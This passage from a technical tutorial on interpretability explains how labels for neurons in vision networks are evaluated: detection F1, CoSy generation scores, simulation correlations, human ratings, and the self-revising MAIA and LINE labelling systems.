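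"Banana" has high precision and low recall, so it is too narrow. "Bright colours" has the opposite pattern and is too broad. Its F1 is 0.69, only slightly above the 0.67 that a VLM gets by marking every patch.

The last column corrects for this by averaging two F1 scores, one for the patches that fit the label and one for those that don't. Meissen and colleagues appear to do the same. Ordinary F1 always lies between precision and recall, but their label "Neutral or Negative Facial Expressions" has an F1 of 0.45 with precision and recall both at 0.51. Another of their failed labels, "Old Wooden Interior Background", has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. Averaging would produce these scores if GPT-4.1 had marked about nine of 100 active images as fitting and no inactive ones, so this label was probably too narrow.

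Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating patches makes scores easy to compare, but it inflates precision. The label "yellow curved edge" fits 85% of activating patches and 15% of the others. If only 2% of all patches activate the neuron, only about one in ten of the patches that fit the label would activate it. A researcher who wants to use the label to predict activations in ordinary photographs should also report precision at the natural activation rate.

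A convolutional neuron is usually active somewhere in an image, so the researcher also has to decide what counts as activating. One option is to draw the activating patches from the top 2% and the others from the bottom half. This leaves out the middle of the range, so the score will be somewhat inflated. None of the patches should come from the mosaic. With 100 activating patches, a recall of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish labels scoring 0.83 and 0.87.

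As in the mosaic audit, the VLM that marks the patches should come from a different model family than the one that wrote the label, so that it is less likely to make the same mistake.

To check the test itself, Meissen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the directions for 14 known facial attributes, such as eyeglasses and beards. The attributes' true names averaged 88.2%, and GPT-4.1's labels averaged 85.2%. The true names score below 100% because the directions don't match the attributes perfectly. GPT-4.1's average includes the label "Dark/Black Lipstick" for red lipstick, so individual labels can be wrong even when the average is high.

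### When a wrong label scores well

Meissen and colleagues also warn that a wrong label can score well if it tends to apply to the same images as the right one. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons and its label is "cat". Let $Y=1$ if an image contains the true concept, $\tilde Y=1$ if it fits the label and $\hat Y=1$ if it activates the neuron. To keep the algebra simple, they assume that the conditional probabilities are the same in both directions:

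$$c = P(\tilde Y=1 \mid Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid \tilde Y=1)$$

$$\phi = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1)$$

Here $c$ measures how often cats and cartons appear together, and $\phi$ measures how reliably the neuron detects cartons. The share of activating images that fit the label is

$$P(\tilde Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1) = c\,\phi + P(\tilde Y=1 \mid Y=0)\,(1-\phi) \approx c\,\phi$$

This assumes that cats affect the activation only through the cartons that come with them. The second term covers images that activate the neuron without containing a carton. It is small if the neuron is reliable, so the approximation drops it. By the same argument, the share of fitting images that activate the neuron is also about $c\,\phi$. Precision and recall are then equal, and

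$$F_1 \approx \frac{2\,(c\,\phi)^2}{2\,c\,\phi} = c\,\phi$$

With $c=0.7$ and $\phi=0.95$, the wrong label scores about 0.67. A correct label would get the same score if the neuron detected its concept only moderately well ($c=1$, $\phi=0.67$), so the test can't distinguish the two cases.

A balanced test set makes the problem worse. The derivation uses probabilities for ordinary images, where most images that fit neither the label nor the concept are easy to reject. Suppose cats, cartons and activations each occur in 2% of images. In a test set of 100 activating images and 100 random non-activating ones, "cat" fits about 67 of the activating images and fewer than one of the others, which gives an F1 score of about 0.80.

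Adding test patches that match only one of the two descriptions solves this problem. If the neuron stays inactive on 30 patches of cats without cartons, the label is wrong, no matter how high its F1 was on random patches. The researcher has to think of cartons to run this test, so the contrastive and lower-ranked patches are worth examining first.

A low score is just as ambiguous. Of the 512 face features that Meissen and colleagues labelled, more than half got no label scoring above 0.75 from either of two procedures. The labels may have been poor, or the features may have had no short description.

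### Generation

Detection needs photographs that fit the label, and a probing set may have few of them. The CoSy benchmark uses generated pictures instead, along with a control set of ordinary photographs. Let $A_1$ be the neuron's activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ its activations on the controls. CoSy calculates two scores:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\mu(A_1)-\mu(A_0)}{\sigma(A_0)}$$

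The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control does. The MAD, or mean activation difference, measures the gap between the two averages in standard deviations of the controls. In the same notation, the relative mean activation that Bouanani and colleagues use is

$$\frac{\mu(A_1)}{\max_x a(x)}$$

Suppose three controls give activations of 1, 2 and 4, three generated pictures give 3, 5 and 6, and the highest activation in the probing set is 10. The generated picture has the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The MAD is about 1.9 and the relative mean activation is 0.47.

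Testing on generated images is good at exposing labels that are too broad, since many pictures of "bright colours" will be red or blue, but it misses labels that are too narrow. Almost every picture of a banana is yellow and curved, so "banana" could have an AUC close to 1 even though it fits only 20 of the 100 activating patches in the detection example. The test doesn't include other yellow things, such as lemons or taxis. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that CoSy may favour specific concepts and that neither of its scores passes all the sanity checks in a 2025 study of such measures. They also find that the AUC often reaches its maximum, where it can't rank good labels.

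The result also depends on which model generates the images. Three methods labelled one neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes "swim suit", "swimwear" and "swimsuit". On CoSy these labels scored 0.42, 0.29 and 0.50, no better than chance. Yet when Zaigrajew and colleagues generated their own pictures of "swim suit" during labelling, the neuron's average activation on them was 5.5, about twice the level that only 1% of photographs exceed. The cause of the gap isn't clear, but a researcher who saw only the CoSy scores would have rejected all three labels, so it is worth taking a minute to look at the generated pictures before trusting a low score.

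No suitable generator exists for some kinds of image. Bouanani and colleagues had to skip this test for their model of skin images and rely on simulation alone.

A related test is to remove the labelled object from a real photograph and keep the rest of the picture. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with an image editor, using photographs that activated a neuron. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to almost zero. This is stronger evidence for the label than a high activation on a generated volcano, because the rest of the landscape stayed in place. But the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so an unchanged activation doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

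### Simulation

Simulation uses the whole range of activations. For each image $x_i$ in a set of ordinary photographs, a model uses the label to produce a prediction $u_i$. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(u_i-\bar u)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}}$$

The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Both Bouanani and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues use SigLIP's score for how well the label fits the image as the prediction $u_i$.

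The table gives AUC and simulation results from Zaigrajew and colleagues for 100 neurons in the final pooled layer of each network. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network and training images | LINE, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | Describe-and-Dissect, AUC | LINE, $r$ | CLIP-Dissect, $r$ | Describe-and-Dissect, $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
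| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |

For all four networks, CLIP-Dissect has a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect but a lower correlation, so the two tests give opposite results. Describe-and-Dissect has the highest correlations for the networks trained on scenes. The advantage of a fixed word list over free text on CoSy may therefore be due as much to the test as to the labels.

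The correlations look alarmingly low, but rare concepts make them low even for good labels. Suppose the predictions are perfect, with $u_i=1$ for the share $p$ of images that contain the concept and 0 for the rest. If the concept raises the activation by $d$ standard deviations on average, then

$$r = d\,\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

A concept that raises the activation by three standard deviations and appears in 1% of images gives a correlation of $r=0.30$. If it appears in only 0.1% of images, as a single ImageNet class does, $r$ is 0.09. Real predictions are noisy, which lowers the correlation further. Comparing labels for the same neuron on the same images is therefore better than judging a correlation by its size.

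The formula also shows why simulation penalises narrow labels and generation does not. When $p$ is small, a label that covers twice as many images can have a higher correlation even if the average increase in activation is slightly smaller. Zaigrajew and colleagues saw this effect when they used each neuron's three best labels instead of one. Over all their networks, the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, while the AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

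*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* runs the simulation on captions instead of pictures. The researchers divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and LLaVA, a VLM, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. A Gemma language model then writes a label for an SAE feature, using the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate it. The same model receives the label and the captions for ten new images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicts each patch's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

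Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 over 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and image collection. As a control, shuffling the captions for one combination lowered its score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions did carry information about the activations. Gemma language models with 2, 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters scored 0.20, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33, so increasing the size beyond 12 billion did not improve the score.

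The researchers also asked people to do the same task for two features. On the 14 images with at least one active patch, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so this is weak evidence for using the method in place of human judgement. The language model did better than the average person on both features, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for "branches" and 0.88 against 0.63 for "water".

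A low score from this procedure is hard to interpret because the captions, the label, the predictions or the feature may be at fault. The researchers also point out that many of the resulting labels are generic. They expect that recent VLMs can make the predictions directly from the images, which would be more natural for a mosaic of patches. The VLM would receive a label and some new patches and give each patch a number from 0 to 10, and these numbers would then be correlated with the activations.

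### Testing low-level labels

Low-level labels are hard to test with generated images. Image generators learn mostly from pictures with captions, so a request for "yellow surface with a curved edge" may produce a chair or a vase. The pattern may also be the wrong size. A neuron in conv3_3 of VGG-16 responds to a region 40 pixels wide, so a stripe 60 pixels wide would not fit inside it. Even if the size is right, averaging the activation over the whole map can dilute the response to a small striped area.

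A late neuron in ResNet-50 shows how this test can favour object names. Its average activation was 2.66 for pictures of French horns and 2.57 for pictures of safety pins. CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "bikes", with an AUC of 0.95. The obvious link between these objects is thin, curved metal, and the language model that Zaigrajew and colleagues used proposed a label about curved shapes. But pictures generated from that label gave an average of only 0.28, so "French horn" became the label. The neuron may need metal as well as curves, or the generator may have drawn the wrong kind of curve, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

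For simple patterns, the researcher can replace the image generator with a few lines of code. To test "thin diagonal stripes", the code could draw stripes in five widths and eight orientations, 40 pictures in all, and record the neuron's activation for each. If the label is right, the activation should peak at small widths and diagonal angles. If the neuron responds equally to every angle, the researcher should drop "diagonal" from the label. Drawing the images with code gives exact control over size, colour and contrast, but it doesn't work for textures that are hard to draw, such as fur.

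Detection is a better default for low-level labels in middle layers, since it uses real patches at their original scale. But it depends on the VLM recognising the property in a small, enlarged patch. The researcher can check this with 50 drawn patches with the property and 50 without it, prepared in the same way as the real ones. If the VLM sorts only 60 of the 100 correctly, a low F1 is weak evidence against the neuron's label. There is less reason to use a VLM in the first layer, because a 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights and the researcher can read the orientation and colours directly from them.

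SigLIP simulation has a weakness similar to that of generation, because SigLIP, like CLIP, is probably less sensitive to fine texture than to objects. The caption-based version at least uses descriptions of small patches, written in response to a prompt for texture and colour.

Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Describe-and-Dissect, which uses crops, did poorly on CoSy in both early and late layers. They attribute this to the crops misleading the captioner, and question whether cropping is viable even in early layers. If correct, their conclusion would count against the whole approach of labelling patches. Their own method kept an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer.

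The objection is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cropping. Describe-and-Dissect also captions each crop separately and merges the captions without seeing the images, and either step could explain vague labels. CoSy tests the labels on whole generated images, which favors methods that describe whole images. A high AUC in an early layer is also weak evidence that a label is correct. Images of zebras would activate a neuron that responds to stripes, so the wrong label "zebra" could score well. A fair test would use the same VLM to label the same neurons from crops and from whole images, then score both sets of labels by detection on patches.

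### Asking people

People can judge low-level and object-level labels without a generator or a second model. In the human study by Bai and colleagues, raters judged how well each label described a neuron's top-activating images. They chose the label from Describe-and-Dissect as the best more than twice as often as the label from the strongest earlier method. This result contrasts sharply with Describe-and-Dissect's CoSy scores. Raters who see only the top images can favor a label that describes them well, even if it also describes images that don't activate the neuron.

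Another common shortcut is to score new labels by their text similarity to descriptions that people have already written. Bai and colleagues found that labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than real labelling methods did. Since a meaningless word can outscore actual descriptions, the score can't show which method is best. Differences in phrasing between annotators probably contribute to this result, since a generic word may be moderately similar to all their descriptions while a precise label is close to only a few.

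The "depictions" result suggests checking every test in this section with two baselines. One gives every neuron the same label, such as "picture", and the other shuffles the real labels so that each neuron gets another neuron's label. A useful test scores both baselines much lower than the real labels.

### Systems that test and revise their own labels

The tests so far judge a finished label, but some systems run tests while they are still looking for one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses GPT-4V to write short Python programs that run experiments on a neuron. The programs can find the neuron's top 15 images in the ImageNet validation set, generate new images, edit existing ones and record the activations. GPT-4V receives the results and either designs another experiment or gives a final description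 and label.

For example, if the top images show bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer affects the neuron's activation. It can also prompt a second copy of GPT-4V to describe the active regions, without giving it the earlier results. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, where the model interprets each new result as support for its first hypothesis.

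To evaluate neuron labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron, according to the label, and seven that should not. They did this for labels from MAIA, from MILAN and from human experts who used MAIA's tools, which gave 42 prompts per neuron. A separate copy of GPT-4 then picked, for each label, the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least. If a label is good, pictures made from the first seven should activate the neuron strongly and pictures made from the other seven should not. Because the pool includes prompts written for rival labels, "bananas" could score lower than "yellow curved surfaces" if the pictures for the second label activate the neuron more. The test only compares labels from these three sources, so it can't reveal a mistake that all three share.

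The researchers ran this test on 100 neurons from each of three models, two of them convolutional. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's for all three models, and often about as well as those written by experts, who labeled a quarter of the neurons.

Real neurons have no known correct description to check a label against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons whose selectivity they knew. Each is a program that finds a given concept in an image and outputs its confidence as the activation. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description closer to the label.

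| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
| --- | --- |
| MAIA and MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA and human experts | 53% |
| Human experts and MILAN | 83% |

The test on synthetic neurons is the most direct evidence that experiments lead to correct labels, because the comparison doesn't depend on a generator or a similarity score. But synthetic neurons are easier to label than real ones, because they respond only to simple concepts that a segmentation model can find and have none of the weak, unrelated responses of a trained channel. MILAN is also a small captioning model from 2022, so part of MAIA's lead may come from GPT-4V rather than from the experiments.

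MAIA did worse with only generated images or only the top-activating photographs than with both. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator, improved its results. The image editor often caused errors, and it worked better when MAIA asked it to replace a bow tie with "a plain shirt" than when MAIA asked it to remove the bow tie. Rott Shaham and colleagues still recommend human supervision because MAIA sometimes draws conclusions from a few images or sticks to its first hypothesis.

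A practical test suggests that MAIA's conclusions are still useful. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against the same kind of background, then tested it with the backgrounds changed. MAIA examined 50 neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A classifier using only those 22 neurons was 83.7% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 random neurons.

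LINE, the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, is simpler. Its language model never receives an image and has to improve the label from a list of words and scores:

1. Find the ImageNet classes that activate the neuron most. Put the top five on a scoreboard with five random classes.
2. Have Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, propose a new label based on the scores so far.
3. Generate five pictures from the label, with varied angles and lighting, and add the neuron's average activation on them to the scoreboard.
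4. Repeat the last two steps ten times.
5. Ask for one broader label that summarises the top three, test it in the same way and return the label with the highest score.

For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model then generated "weightlifting", which scored higher, followed by the summary "table-based exercise", which scored lower. Across the six networks evaluated, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect, though a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers. When the researchers allowed 20 rounds instead of ten, the scores rose quickly for about five rounds and levelled off after 15.

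LINE searches for labels whose generated images activate the neuron, and CoSy scores labels in almost the same way, using the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. Its correlations, which don't involve generated images, were about the same with either generator. LINE is therefore probably better than the other methods, but by less than the difference in AUC.

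Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose LINE tests 21 labels that are all equally good, with an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 between pictures. With five pictures per label, the winner's score would be about 2.8 on average. Scoring the winning label on a new set of pictures removes this bias and takes little compute compared with the search.

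LINE's search is slow, taking about 380 to 530 seconds per neuron on A100 and H100 GPUs. Image generation took 88% of the time in the runs with a timing breakdown. At 500 seconds each, the 1,376 convolutional neurons in AlexNet would take about eight days on one GPU. The search can also find only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, because a label for a second, weaker feature won't reach the top of the scoreboard.

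Labels from a mosaic could be a better starting point for LINE than ImageNet class names, particularly in early and middle layers. The researcher would put the low-level and object-level labels on the initial scoreboard and let the language model propose alternatives to both. Nobody seems to have tried this. The loop would still be biased toward labels that are easy to draw, so the researcher should make the final choice between "French horn" and "thin curved metal" by testing detection on real patches that were not used in the mosaic or the loop.
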